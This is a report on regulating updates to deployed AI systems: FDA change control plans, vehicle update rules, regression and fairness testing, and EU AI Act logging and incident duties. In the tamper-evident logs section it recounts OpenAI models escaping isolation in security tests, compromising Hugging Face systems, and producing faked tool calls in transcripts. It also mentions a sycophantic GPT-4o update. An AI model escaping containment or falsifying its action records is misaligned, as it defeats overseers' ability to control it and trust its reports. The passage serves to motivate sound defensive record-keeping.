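The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the performance the maker expects from it. The FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker states how often it will make the changes, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan can allow local versions, so one authorisation may cover products that behave differently in different hospitals.

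The **modification protocol** sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release it. It includes pass marks for each change and any triggers for retraining, such as a certain amount of new data or observed drift. The maker should compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one, which helps prevent small declines from adding up to a large one. If a version fails and the maker cannot trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and not release that version. The decision rules in AEGIS, the method Afdideh and colleagues developed, could form part of such a protocol.

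The **impact assessment** covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For the sepsis predictor, the maker would have to consider whether retraining on results from a new analyser could make the model worse for hospitals that keep the old one.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker tests and releases new versions itself. If the maker later applies to make a change outside the plan, it should summarise what it has already changed, but the FDA does not intend to review those changes again. The FDA may therefore never examine the test results for a version that hospitals use for years.

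### What falls outside a plan

A plan covers only changes that would otherwise need a new application. For smaller changes, such as most bug fixes, the maker only needs to keep records. A plan cannot change the product's intended use. The FDA also thinks few changes to the product's indications for use (the patients and conditions it is for) would be suitable for a plan, because their safety is hard to judge beforehand.

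A listed change also loses its protection if the maker departs from the protocol. In one hypothetical case in the guidance, a company retrains as planned its software for recommending ventilator settings, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one it specified, so it needs a new application. A maker that releases a product in breach of its plan risks seizure or an injunction.

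The guidance also contains a newer version of the patient monitor example that Gerke and colleagues discussed in 2020. The software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original.

The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original sensitivity is 85 percent and the margin is two percentage points. The maker must show, with 95 percent confidence, that the new version catches more than 83 percent of episodes. If the new version catches 84.5 percent in a test of 1,000 episodes, the lower confidence limit is 82.6 percent and the version fails. With the same result in 4,000 episodes, the limit is 83.6 percent and the version passes, so the size of the test set can matter as much as the margin.

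In a second scenario, the retrained model has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before but can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this but needs a new application to do so, because its plan contained no methods for testing predictions.

This deals with the new claim but perhaps not with the problem Gerke and colleagues raised, that staff might come to distrust alarms that sound too early. Suppose the retrained model had also reduced false alarms, and the maker had advertised nothing new. The model would have met both pass marks, but the alarms would still have started sounding earlier. The plan would have prevented this only if it had included a limit on timing.

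### Few makers have used the option

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them, or 5.4 percent, had a predetermined change control plan. For 72 percent of these plans, public records listed all four elements the study looked for: a list of modifications, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Some of the other plans may contain elements that the public summaries leave out.

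Nobody has established why uptake is so low. Dabek and colleagues conclude only that there are barriers yet to be identified. They also found the process generally accessible to makers with different levels of experience, which is some evidence against the idea that only large companies can manage it. Several other explanations are plausible:

- The guidance is recent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of data up to April 2026, found 34 AI products for radiology with plans, and 22 of them received clearance in 2025.
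- Makers may be waiting for evidence that plans save time, a possibility raised in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*
- A plan makes the first application longer and gives the FDA more to question. If the two sides cannot resolve a problem with the plan, the agency may authorise the device once the maker withdraws the plan. A company in a hurry to start selling could decide not to include one.
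- Many makers may not intend to retrain, which would fit the very low share of AI devices with a reported update using new data.

If the last explanation is the main one, we can learn little about the plans themselves from the 5.4 percent figure, because a company that never changes its model doesn't need a plan. It would be more useful to know what share of the makers that want to update their models have a plan, but no one has published that figure.

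At least one maker has used its plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the company behind Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, updated it without a new application. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The company also had to ensure that no patient's data was used in both training and testing, and to check that the new version was no worse than the old one for subgroups of patients.

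Outsiders often can't tell what a plan allows. The radiology review scored the public documents on an eight-point scale based on the FDA's guidance, and the scores ranged from 0 to 8, with a mean of 5. For nine of the 34 products, the FDA's database and the product's summary did not match. None of the summaries described continuous performance monitoring or the level of drift that would trigger retraining, but neither is on the FDA's list of what public documents should include. A hospital may therefore know that its supplier is allowed to retrain the model but not what would trigger retraining.

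Other regulators are moving in the same direction. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalised principles for such plans. A proposed reform would add the plans to EU medical device law. Article 43(4) of the AI Act already exempts planned changes, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed the planning must be.

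### Approving the process instead: UN Regulation 156

Vehicle regulators approve a company's process for managing updates instead of the updates themselves. UN Regulation No. 156, a 2020 rule that the EU and Japan apply, requires a carmaker to have a software update management system. An authority examines the carmaker's procedures for recording software versions, checking that an update suits the vehicles that will receive it, and deciding whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's existing approvals. The certificate for the system lasts up to three years.

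The carmaker can then release most updates without asking the authority. It must return to the authority only if it concludes that an update affects an approved characteristic, such as the braking system. Carmakers can also assign an identification number to the software relevant to an approval, which allows an inspector to check the version in a particular car.

This approach is more flexible than an FDA plan because a carmaker can respond to a fault that nobody foresaw, but the authority has not agreed to any pass mark for the next update. Suppose a carmaker retrains the model that recognises pedestrians. The car still passes the official emergency-braking tests, so the carmaker concludes that the update does not affect the approval. If the model has become worse at recognising people in dark clothing in the rain, the carmaker may have followed every procedure and still released a more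 dangerous car.

Under an FDA plan, the maker would have had to meet a minimum level of performance that the regulator had accepted, although performance in rain would count only if the test included it. But a useful change that the plan doesn't cover has to wait for a new application. Under both systems, the company runs the tests and interprets the results, and no outsider has to confirm them before release. The regulator can act later, for instance through a recall, but by then people will have been using the update.

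### Testing whether a new version is worse

Both systems therefore depend on the quality of the maker's own evidence. Checking a new version from scratch can take many labels. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) shows how to reduce the number by comparing the new version with the old one. When the two versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases cannot make one version better than the other.

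Let Δ be the new version's error rate minus the old version's, and ρ the share of cases on which they disagree. Then

|Δ| ≤ ρ

The maker runs both versions on the same live cases, using only the old version's answers, and chooses a tolerance ε for the increase in errors, Δ, that it would accept. Balachandran's method, called DISCERN, first estimates ρ, the rate at which the two versions disagree. If ρ is reliably below ε, DISCERN certifies the update without any labels. Otherwise, experts label a sample of the disagreements until there is enough evidence either that Δ is below ε, so the update is safe to release, or that Δ is above zero, so the update is a regression.

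Suppose the sepsis predictor's maker runs versions 1.0 and 1.1 on 10,000 admissions, 200 of them with sepsis, and the two versions disagree about 300 patients. Reviewers check those 300 and find:

| | Patients | With sepsis | Version 1.0 right | Version 1.1 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only version 1.0 gives an alert | 220 | 20 | 20 | 200 |
| Only version 1.1 gives an alert | 80 | 8 | 72 | 8 |
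| All disagreements | 300 | 28 | 92 | 208 |

Version 1.1 makes 116 fewer errors, so Δ is −1.16 percentage points. At ten minutes per record, the reviewers need 50 hours, rather than the nearly 1,700 it would take to check all 10,000 patients. If the versions had disagreed about only ten patients and the tolerance were half a percentage point, nobody would have needed to check any records.

But version 1.1 also misses 12 more cases of sepsis, which reduces sensitivity from 80 to 74 percent. It makes fewer errors overall only because it gives fewer false alarms. DISCERN also works if some errors are given more weight than others, and here the choice of weights determines whether version 1.1 counts as better. If one missed case is as bad as 11 or more false alarms, version 1.1 is worse. The bound becomes |Δ| ≤ Bρ, where B is the weight of the worst error, so larger weights make it harder to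 approve an update without labels. A regulator that accepted a "no-regression" certificate without checking the weights could approve a version that misses more sepsis.

Balachandran's method keeps the probability of ever giving a false verdict at or below a chosen level, such as 5 percent, however often the maker looks at the results. The number of labels it needs grows in proportion to ρ²/ε², where ρ is the disagreement rate, compared with ρ/ε² for random labelling. At 3 percent disagreement, the maker therefore needs very roughly 3 percent as many labels as with random labelling. Balachandran also proves that no method with the same guarantee can do much better.

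In tests on 785 pairs of old and new models, DISCERN detected 98.6 percent of the harmful updates and raised no false alarms. It certified 56 percent of the harmless updates without labels. When it needed labels, it used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. Most of the pairs were small classifiers, but 70 were language models fine-tuned to classify text. One form of compression that an engineer might have assumed was safe typically reduced accuracy by 14 percentage points, while two forms that are more common had almost no effect.

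The guarantee depends on several conditions:

- Cases must come independently from a stable population. When Balachandran simulated drift, the method's error limits were wrong in 6.4 percent of runs with gradual change and 15.9 percent with sudden bursts, instead of at most 5 percent. Using only recent cases reduced these figures to 0.01 and 6.5 percent.
- The decision to label a case must not depend on how it turned out. A hospital that reviewed only the cases that led to complaints would get a biased result.
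- An answer must be right or wrong in a way that depends only on the answer itself. This excludes most free text.

Comparing the two versions of the sepsis predictor is also difficult because nurses respond to version 1.0's alerts during the test. If treatment prevents sepsis in a patient whom only version 1.0 flagged, version 1.1's failure to flag that patient will be counted as correct. This would bias the comparison towards version 1.1.

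A certificate also covers only the change from one version to the next. If the old version has become unreliable, a new one that is "no worse" may still be poor. DISCERN can limit the risk of a false verdict across an unlimited series of updates, but each true verdict allows a decline of up to ε, and these declines can add up. The maker would therefore still need to compare new versions with the original, as the FDA recommends.

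### Testing whether a change stayed where it should

Many updates are meant to change a model's answers only in some cases. Suppose a hiring vendor announces an update that will change how its tool ranks applicants for management jobs. Applicants for shop jobs would want to know that nothing has changed for them. A test of the overall error rate would not show whether it had, because new mistakes about some applicants can cancel out corrections for others.

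Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a "declared change envelope", a region of inputs that the developer specifies before training the update. The developer publishes a hash of the description, so it cannot redraw the region afterwards to fit the results. Any changed decision outside the region E counts as leakage:

λ = P(the two versions decide differently | the input is outside E)

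The developer then runs both versions on real inputs from outside the region. The certificate states that λ is at most ε, and an update that leaks more than this has only a small, fixed probability of being certified, however often the developer checks. The test needs no labels because it compares the two models with each other rather than with the correct answers. It assumes that the inputs are a random sample of real use and that the developer did not use them to train or choose the update.

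Usama and Qadir tested updates to language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven fields. Most updates affected far more than their developers would have declared. When they fine-tuned models for a particular field or policy, only about 7 to 36 percent of the changed decisions were inside the declared region. One medical update changed 9.9 percent of the non-medical decisions, and 7.7 percent switched between right and wrong, even though accuracy outside medicine rose by 1.1 percentage points.

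Training each new model to also reproduce the old one's decisions on unlabelled questions greatly reduced the leakage. Several types of update could then get a certificate for 5 percent leakage using a few hundred to a few thousand inputs. The drawback was usually small, although one of the two main models lost part of an already small improvement in medicine.

These results matter for change plans because the FDA and the AI Act both let makers rely on changes they declared beforehand. They suggest that a maker's description of the changes it intended is poor evidence of the changes it made. The certificate also has gaps. A developer could declare a region so large that almost nothing is outside it, so a regulator would need to know how much of normal use the region covers. A 5 percent limit can also allow serious harm to a small group. Among 20,000 applicants for shop jobs, it would allow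 1,000 changed decisions. If 800 of the applicants were returning from a career break, the update could reverse the decisions for all of them and still pass.

### Auditing fairness while the model changes

An auditor who has measured a hiring tool's bias might want to tell the vendor which updates would not change that result. One earlier approach, by Yan and Zhang in 2022, required the new model to give the same answers on the cases the auditor had used. But the auditor needed so many cases that the vendor could hardly change the model.

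Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, require only that the fairness measure stays the same. They concentrate on statistical parity, the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions:

μ(f) = |P(f(x) = 1 | group A) − P(f(x) = 1 | group B)|

The vendor gives the auditor a random sample of the current model's decisions and describes the class of models from which it will choose a replacement, such as all scoring formulas that use the same 20 criteria. The auditor estimates the current model's gap and looks for members of the class that have the same gap, or as close to it as the class allows. The class is "weakly auditable" if a limited sample is enough to find one such model, and "strongly auditable" if it is enough to identify all of them and exclude the rest. In both cases, the result must be accurate to within a chosen margin ε with probability at least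 1 − δ.

Ajarra and Basu prove that every finite class is auditable in both senses. For infinite classes, they introduce the SP dimension, a measure of complexity that determines how large a sample a weak audit needs. Some extremely flexible classes are not auditable even in the weak sense. In practice, auditing is probably more limited than the result for finite classes suggests. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters belongs to a finite class, but that class has 2 to the power of 16 billion members, and no auditor could list the acceptable ones.

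The theory also assumes that the vendor describes the class honestly and that future applicants resemble those in the sample. Above all, it preserves only the number the auditor chose to measure. Suppose the old tool shortlists 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, and the new one shortlists 10 percent of men and 4 percent of women. The gap is six percentage points both times, so statistical parity hasn't changed. But women were 80 percent as likely as men to be shortlisted by the old tool, and are only 40 percent as likely with the new one.

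### Can a plan cover a general-purpose model?

The main objection to approving updates in advance is that somebody has to know what will change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that makers of innovative medical AI often cannot anticipate the changes when they apply for approval. The objection is even stronger for products built on general-purpose language models. The sepsis predictor's maker can list the planned changes because it makes them itself. A hiring vendor that uses another company's model doesn't know what the next release will do differently, and the company that trains the model may not fully know either.

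A plan does not always have to name the exact change, though. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker wants its skin-lesion software to work on more smartphones and tablets. The plan sets minimum requirements for the camera's specifications and the software's performance. Any device that meets both is acceptable, including phones that did not exist when the FDA reviewed the plan. A vendor of hiring software could set requirements for replacement language models in the same way.

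A few specifications describe most of what matters about a camera, but no short list does this for a language model, so its updates are harder to approve in advance. For example, a plan that used OpenAI's automated tests as its criteria for approval would have allowed the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

How serious this is depends on what the product does with the model. If a hiring tool only decides whether an applicant goes on the shortlist, the vendor can compare those decisions before and after the change. If it can reliably tell which decisions were right, it could use DISCERN to check whether errors have increased. It could also measure the gap between men and women directly. A replacement model might behave quite differently in conversation without affecting the shortlist. To make the comparison, the vendor must run both models on the same applicants, which it can do if the supplier gives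 notice and keeps the old model available for a few months. If the supplier changes the model silently, the old version will be gone by the time the vendor notices.

For a chatbot or a tool that writes clinical notes, the objection is much harder to answer. Balachandran's guarantees do not cover open-ended text. Usama and Qadir found that processing an unchanged model's requests in different batches altered the substance of 11 to 21 percent of its chat responses. No update they tested could get a certificate for this kind of use. Declaring a region would not help when a supplier replaces the whole model, because the change could affect any request.

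A maker could still put some narrow requirements in a plan, such as a maximum share of notes that omit a prescribed drug. A pass mark for the update to the AI scribe in San Francisco would be much harder to write, because the rheumatologists could only judge whether the new notes were better after reading them.

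## What should a deployed system record?

When a supplier changes a model without announcing it, the old version may be gone before anyone notices a problem. An investigator then has to rely on whatever the system recorded at the time. Suppose a hiring tool rejected an applicant in August, and in December the applicant asks why. The tool's vendor uses a language model hosted on another company's servers. The tool read the résumé, checked the applicant's foreign diploma in an online register and gave a score of 58 out of 100, below the employer's cut-off of 60.

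To explain the rejection, the investigator needs a record of eight things:

| Record | What the investigator cannot establish without it |
|---|---|
| Input: the résumé and job criteria as the model received them | Whether the software lost a page or garbled a date before the model read it |
| Output: the score and any accompanying text | Whether the tool gave a low score or somebody misread the result |
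| Exact versions of the model and the vendor's software | Whether an earlier audit covered this version, or an update had introduced a fault |
| Settings: system prompt, criterion weights, cut-off, degree of randomness | Whether the low score came from the model or from the employer's choices |
| Retrieved documents, such as the register's page | Whether the model misread the register or the register was wrong |
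| Tool calls, with what the tool sent and received | Whether the tool searched for a misspelt name or got no reply |
| Human action: who saw the score and what they did | Whether a recruiter considered the application at all |
| Time of each step | Which updates or outages coincided with the decision |

Without a record of the settings, neither side can prove whether the vendor's model or the employer's cut-off was to blame. The record also has to include the precise time, because a fault can affect many more requests in one hour than in another. During the 2025 routing fault at Anthropic, the share of one model's requests sent to the wrong servers rose from 0.8 percent at first to 16 percent in the worst hour.

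### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's edition, the logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let deployers monitor the system in operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for the logs of remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results.

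Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the Act sets no minimum content for logs in any other listed use, including hiring. The vendor therefore decides which of the eight items to log, as long as the logs serve the three purposes. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a bare log might satisfy part of the recording duty but still be useless as evidence that a person could effectively oversee the system, as Article 14 requires.

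The Act also sets different retention periods for logs and for technical documentation:

| Record | Who must keep it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Articles 11 and 18) | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market |
| Automatic logs (Article 19) | Provider, if it controls them | A period appropriate to the system's purpose, at least 6 months |
| Automatic logs (Article 26(6)) | Deployer, if it controls them | The same |

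*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) cites the Act's preamble, under which the documentation should cover the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, and how the provider trained and tested it. This describes the system in general but doesn't show what happened to one applicant in August. The logs might show that, but the employer can delete them 20 times sooner. The employer must keep them for at least six months, so an applicant who complains after seven may find that the employer has deleted them. If national law gave applicants a year to sue, the employer might have trouble defending the deletion, because six months would hardly be "appropriate" to the tool's purpose.

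The log-retention duties leave another gap because they cover only logs under a company's control. The company that runs the language model is probably neither the provider nor the deployer of the hiring tool, so neither duty covers its server records. Mahale notes that when several outside services contribute to a decision, no single organisation has to keep the whole record. Authorities can demand a provider's logs under Article 21(2), but they will get only what the provider chose to record. Companies that breach the retention duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower).

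These duties start in December 2027 for hiring tools and in August 2028 for medical devices, like the Act's other high-risk duties. But Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. It gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. Mahale objects that for 16 months people can demand explanations while nobody has to keep the records that would support them. The right may be weaker than this suggests because, read literally, the exemption for systems already on the market (Article 111(2)) could also cover the duty to explain.

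### The unfinished logging standards

Technical standards may eventually settle what a log should contain. According to Smith (2026) in *Two standards, one architecture*, the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical groundwork, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects such work to Article 12.

Neither is finished. Voting on the draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025), closed on 10 February 2026, and the text had become a final draft by June. It was still at that stage in early December, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes it as covering common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gives June 2027 as the planned date for European publication.

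According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that follows a harmonised European standard can be presumed to comply with the Act only after the Commission has reviewed the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. If publication is delayed past mid-2027, vendors will have little time to build the required logging before the duties begin.

Mahale doubts that the standards have to add much. The Commission asked the standards bodies to cover "all elements referred to in Article 12", but that article leaves open what a system must record. The European draft seems to go further than the request. Its table of contents, in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards institute, lists levels of traceability, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and requirements for storage, retention and privacy. Whether those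 requirements help the investigator will depend on how specific they are.

### Why a complete log may not allow a replay

With all eight items, the investigator could try to rerun the decision. But even without deliberate randomness, the same input might produce 61 instead of the applicant's original 58. This can happen because servers process requests in groups whose size depends on traffic, and the grouping slightly alters the arithmetic.

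Repeated runs can still show how much a rejection depended on chance. If 40 of 100 reruns gave a score of 60 or more, chance played a large part, and a single rerun could not have shown this.

The model must also still be available. Even if it is, its behavior may have changed, as it had for the one model Facchini could audit again after a year. The investigator would not know whether a rerun reflected the system that made the decision.

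Data from outside sources cause a similar problem. If the register has since corrected the applicant's diploma, a rerun will use the corrected entry and might pass the applicant. The log therefore needs to include a copy of what the tool read and the time it read it. Some steps, such as sending a rejection email, should not be rerun.

Mahale proposes 12 requirements for an agent's records, several of which go beyond an ordinary log:

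- The system derives the random numbers for each step from a recorded key, so that a replay can reuse them.
- The record identifies the model's version and numerical precision, the software and chips that ran it, and whether grouping requests can affect the output.
- The provider declares which tools are safe to run again, and a replay refuses to run the unsafe ones and records the refusal.
- Every company involved uses the same identifier for a decision, and the documentation names who holds which part of the record.

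Recording the key used to generate random numbers takes almost no resources if engineers design the system to do it, but they cannot add the key to old records. A shared identifier also takes few resources, but no provider can introduce one alone.

### Recording a decision and explaining it

If the tool's output gives "limited management experience" as the reason for a score, the log proves only that the model wrote those words. Management experience may not have determined the score, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had little to do with its answer. Logging the model's written reasoning has the same weakness.

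An investigator who can still run the model can test it better by changing one fact at a time. Suppose adding five years of management experience leaves the average score at 58, but removing a two-year career break raises it to 67. The break is then the more likely cause of the lower score, even if the tool's output included a different reason.

This becomes harder with an agent, because changing one step can change every later one. Mahale uses a simulated chain of four steps to show how a reasonable test can go wrong. In a hiring agent, the second step might look up the diploma, and the fourth might write a recommendation that follows the lookup 90 percent of the time. The result is a number from 0 to 1 that depends equally on the lookup and the recommendation, and the first and third steps have no effect on it. In the original run, the result was 1.

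If the investigator reruns the lookup and everything after it with new random numbers, the average result falls to 0.5. Rerunning from the useless first step also gives 0.5, because that reruns the lookup too, so the useless step looks as important as the lookup. When the later steps reuse their original random numbers, the first step's measured effect is exactly zero and the lookup's is still −0.5. Mahale therefore wants those numbers in the record.

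Even then, the lookup's measured effect is also zero in about one in ten original runs, because its direct influence and its influence through the recommendation cancel out, so a zero does not show that a step was irrelevant. All these results come from simple simulations. Mahale planned a test on a real system but had no access to one, and no provider has yet tried to meet the 12 requirements.

Many complaints don't need this kind of analysis. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision, and Mahale accepts that the right does not cover how the model produced its output. An employer could perhaps comply by writing that the tool gave a score of 58, the cut-off was 60 and no recruiter read the application. A good record is enough to supply these facts, and the applicant might find them more useful than a theory about the model's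 reasoning.

### Storage is cheap and reading is slow

Suppose a service handles one million sessions a day and each log takes 200 kilobytes. That makes 200 gigabytes a day, or about 37 terabytes over six months. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, storing it all costs about $730 a month.

If reviewers read 1 percent of the sessions at two minutes each, they need about 333 hours a day, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts. At $30 an hour, they cost $10,000 a day. Even keeping every log for ten years, as long as the technical documentation is kept, would eventually cost about $14,600 a month, which is less than two days of reviewers' pay.

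One of Mahale's requirements is to record the probabilities from which the model chose each token, or a summary of them. Storing the full set would greatly increase the size of the logs. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, it takes 200 kilobytes for every token written. A session with 500 tokens of output would grow to about 100 megabytes, and six months of logs to 18,000 terabytes. Mahale expects providers to resist this requirement, and accepts that dropping it makes the analysis less precise but not impossible.

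Sampling is therefore a sensible way to choose which records to read, but it works poorly for choosing which to keep, because a company that stored a random 1 percent of sessions would have no record of the rejected applicant 99 times out of 100.

Reviewers who read sessions at random also find few of the rare errors. If one session in 10,000 contains a serious error, there are 100 a day, and a 1 percent sample includes one of them on average. Suppose an automated filter flags 2 percent of sessions, including 80 of the 100 with errors. Reviewers who read half of the flagged sessions would find about 40 errors in the same 333 hours. They would still need to read some sessions at random to estimate how many errors the filter misses. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question.

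### Privacy, confidentiality and deletion

A complete log of hiring decisions contains many applicants' résumés, with their names, addresses, work histories and sometimes details of illness. The AI Act leaves EU privacy law in force, which overrides both log-retention duties if it requires earlier deletion. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and keep it no longer than necessary. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) therefore includes deletion policies in its record-keeping checks, alongside operational logs, version control and the history of models and datasets.

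The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, while the GDPR limits how long they can be kept but doesn't give a number. Mahale proposes keeping logs for the same ten years as the documentation, but acknowledges not having analysed whether privacy law would allow it. Keeping résumés that long seems hard to justify.

Confidentiality and contracts also limit what can be recorded. An agent's log may contain source code, clients' files or passwords. Some customers of language-model services have contracts under which the supplier deletes each request soon after answering it. This reduces the harm from a leak at the supplier, but nobody can then reconstruct a decision unless the vendor or employer keeps its own copy.

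Redacting a log can remove evidence that an investigator needs. If the log omits names, for example, the investigator cannot check whether a name affected the score. It is better to replace each name with a code and store the key separately, so that only a few people can match codes to names for an investigation.

Restricting access can also slow an investigation, as it did when Anthropic's engineers were tracing the 2025 faults in Claude. A company can prepare for this with an emergency procedure in which a second person approves each access and the system records it.

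Keeping different parts of the record for different periods also helps. A note of the model version, settings and time might take 500 bytes. At one million sessions a day, ten years of these notes would fill less than two terabytes, and they pose little risk to applicants because they contain no names or résumés. The employer could delete the résumés much earlier and keep only a hash of each. An applicant who still had the original file could then prove that the tool had received it.

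### Tamper-evident logs and agents

The organisation that keeps a log may also be the one under investigation, so outsiders need a way to detect changes. In a common design, each entry includes a hash of the previous entry. Altering an old entry changes its hash, which then no longer matches the copy in the next entry. The organisation could still rewrite the whole chain from that point, so it should regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider.

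Such a log can still be incomplete or false, even if its records are signed. A valid signature shows that a particular signer produced a record and that nobody has altered it since, but it doesn't show that the contents are true or that nothing is missing, and it doesn't prevent anyone from deleting the record (Kainan and Hershman, 2026, *Agentic process evidence*).

Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, propose a record for AI agents that write code. A program captures each session, including the instructions, the model's written reasoning, its replies, and every tool call with its result. When the agents' work becomes a saved change to the code, the program signs a statement that names an accountable owner and links the change to hashes of all the sessions behind it. Before the change goes into use, a separate system checks the statement and blocks any change without one.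 Blocking these changes gives people a reason not to delete records, which a signature alone does not.

The program should keep the logs where the agent cannot access them. Kainan and Hershman recount that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal security tests and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent review found faked tool calls in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. If an agent's transcript can contain tool calls that never happened, investigators need records from the tools or from software between the agent and its tools.

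The proposal is a design, and Kainan and Hershman report no results from using it. It also makes some important fields optional. The log must identify the program that runs the agent but may omit the model, and the statement may omit human reviewers. When the log covers models, it has separate fields for the model the user requested and the one that ran, so a reader could detect a redirected request by comparing them.

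Facchini wants providers to supply that information with every model response. Customers would also have to save it, which Facchini's own software did not do in 2025. An identifier for the weights would not show a new safety filter or a change in the servers, so a useful version record would have to cover those too. Customers also have to trust the provider's label unless the provider proves which model it ran.

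## Do monitoring and incident-reporting duties reveal failures?

An investigator can use a good log to reconstruct a decision, but somebody must first suspect that something went wrong. Laws rely on active monitoring and passive reporting to raise that suspicion. In active monitoring, the provider or deployer looks for problems, for example by checking a sample of alerts against diagnoses every month. In passive reporting, companies and regulators wait for nurses, patients or customers to complain, and the law requires companies to pass on the serious cases.

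Waiting for users to report problems works reasonably well for faults that people can see. Users' complaints led Anthropic to the 2025 faults in Claude that its evaluations had missed, and nurses in Michigan complained when sepsis alerts became too frequent. But when an alert fails to sound, users have nothing to report. The Epic Sepsis Model missed two-thirds of the septic patients at the same health system, which researchers discovered by comparing its scores with hospital records.

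### The monitoring plan in Article 72

Article 72 of the EU AI Act, as amended in 2026, requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, and describes its methods in a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks.

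Much of the data has to come from deployers. The maker of the sepsis predictor can count its alerts, but only the hospital knows who had sepsis. Under Article 72, deployers "may" provide data. Article 26 requires them to monitor the system according to its instructions and to inform the provider where relevant. It does not clearly oblige a hospital to hand over thousands of diagnoses, so a provider that wants them needs a contract with the hospital.

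The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, listing the elements it must include, by 2 February 2026. According to Osborne Clarke's edition, the July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance that includes a template, due by 2 September 2027. Two vendors of similar hiring tools could therefore write very different plans. One might compare shortlisting rates for men and women every month, while the other mainly counts customers' complaints. A regulator could object that the second vendor isn't "actively" collecting data, but would have to argue the point instead of citing a missing item on a mandatory list.

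The start date of the monitoring duty is less clear. Articles 72 and 73 are in the same chapter as the right to an explanation, which already applies, while the postponed requirements for high-risk systems are in a different chapter. In practice, monitoring probably has to wait until those requirements start in December 2027 or August 2028, because a provider cannot check compliance with requirements that do not yet bind it. The deadline for the template also suggests that legislators expect the first monitoring plans in late 2027. The exemption for systems already on the market may also cover Articles 72 and 73.

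### What counts as a serious incident

Article 73 covers incident reports. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of the outcomes below. The provider must report it as soon as it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than these deadlines:

| Outcome | Latest report after the provider or deployer becomes aware |
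|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |
| Breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days, or 2 days for a "widespread infringement" |

The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the same company developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the report usually goes to the Commission's AI Office instead.

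Article 73 of the AI Act adds little for the sepsis predictor. It requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU medical device law already covers deaths and injuries.

The reporting deadlines start only when the vendor or employer becomes aware of an incident, which is a problem for a hiring tool. Suppose an update lowers the rate at which the tool shortlists women. Each rejected applicant knows only her own result, so probably nobody will complain. If neither the vendor nor the employer compares the rates, neither becomes aware and the 15-day deadline never starts. Incident reporting can then reveal the problem only if monitoring under Article 72 finds it first.

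### 943 reports about AI medical devices

The United States has much more experience with incident reports, at least for medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. The FDA collects the reports in a public database called MAUDE.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that they could link to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. The paper attributes over 98 percent of the reports to fewer than five devices, compared with about 85 percent for other medical devices. But in its own table, the four most-reported product types account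 for only 82 percent, so it is doubtful that reports about AI are unusually concentrated.

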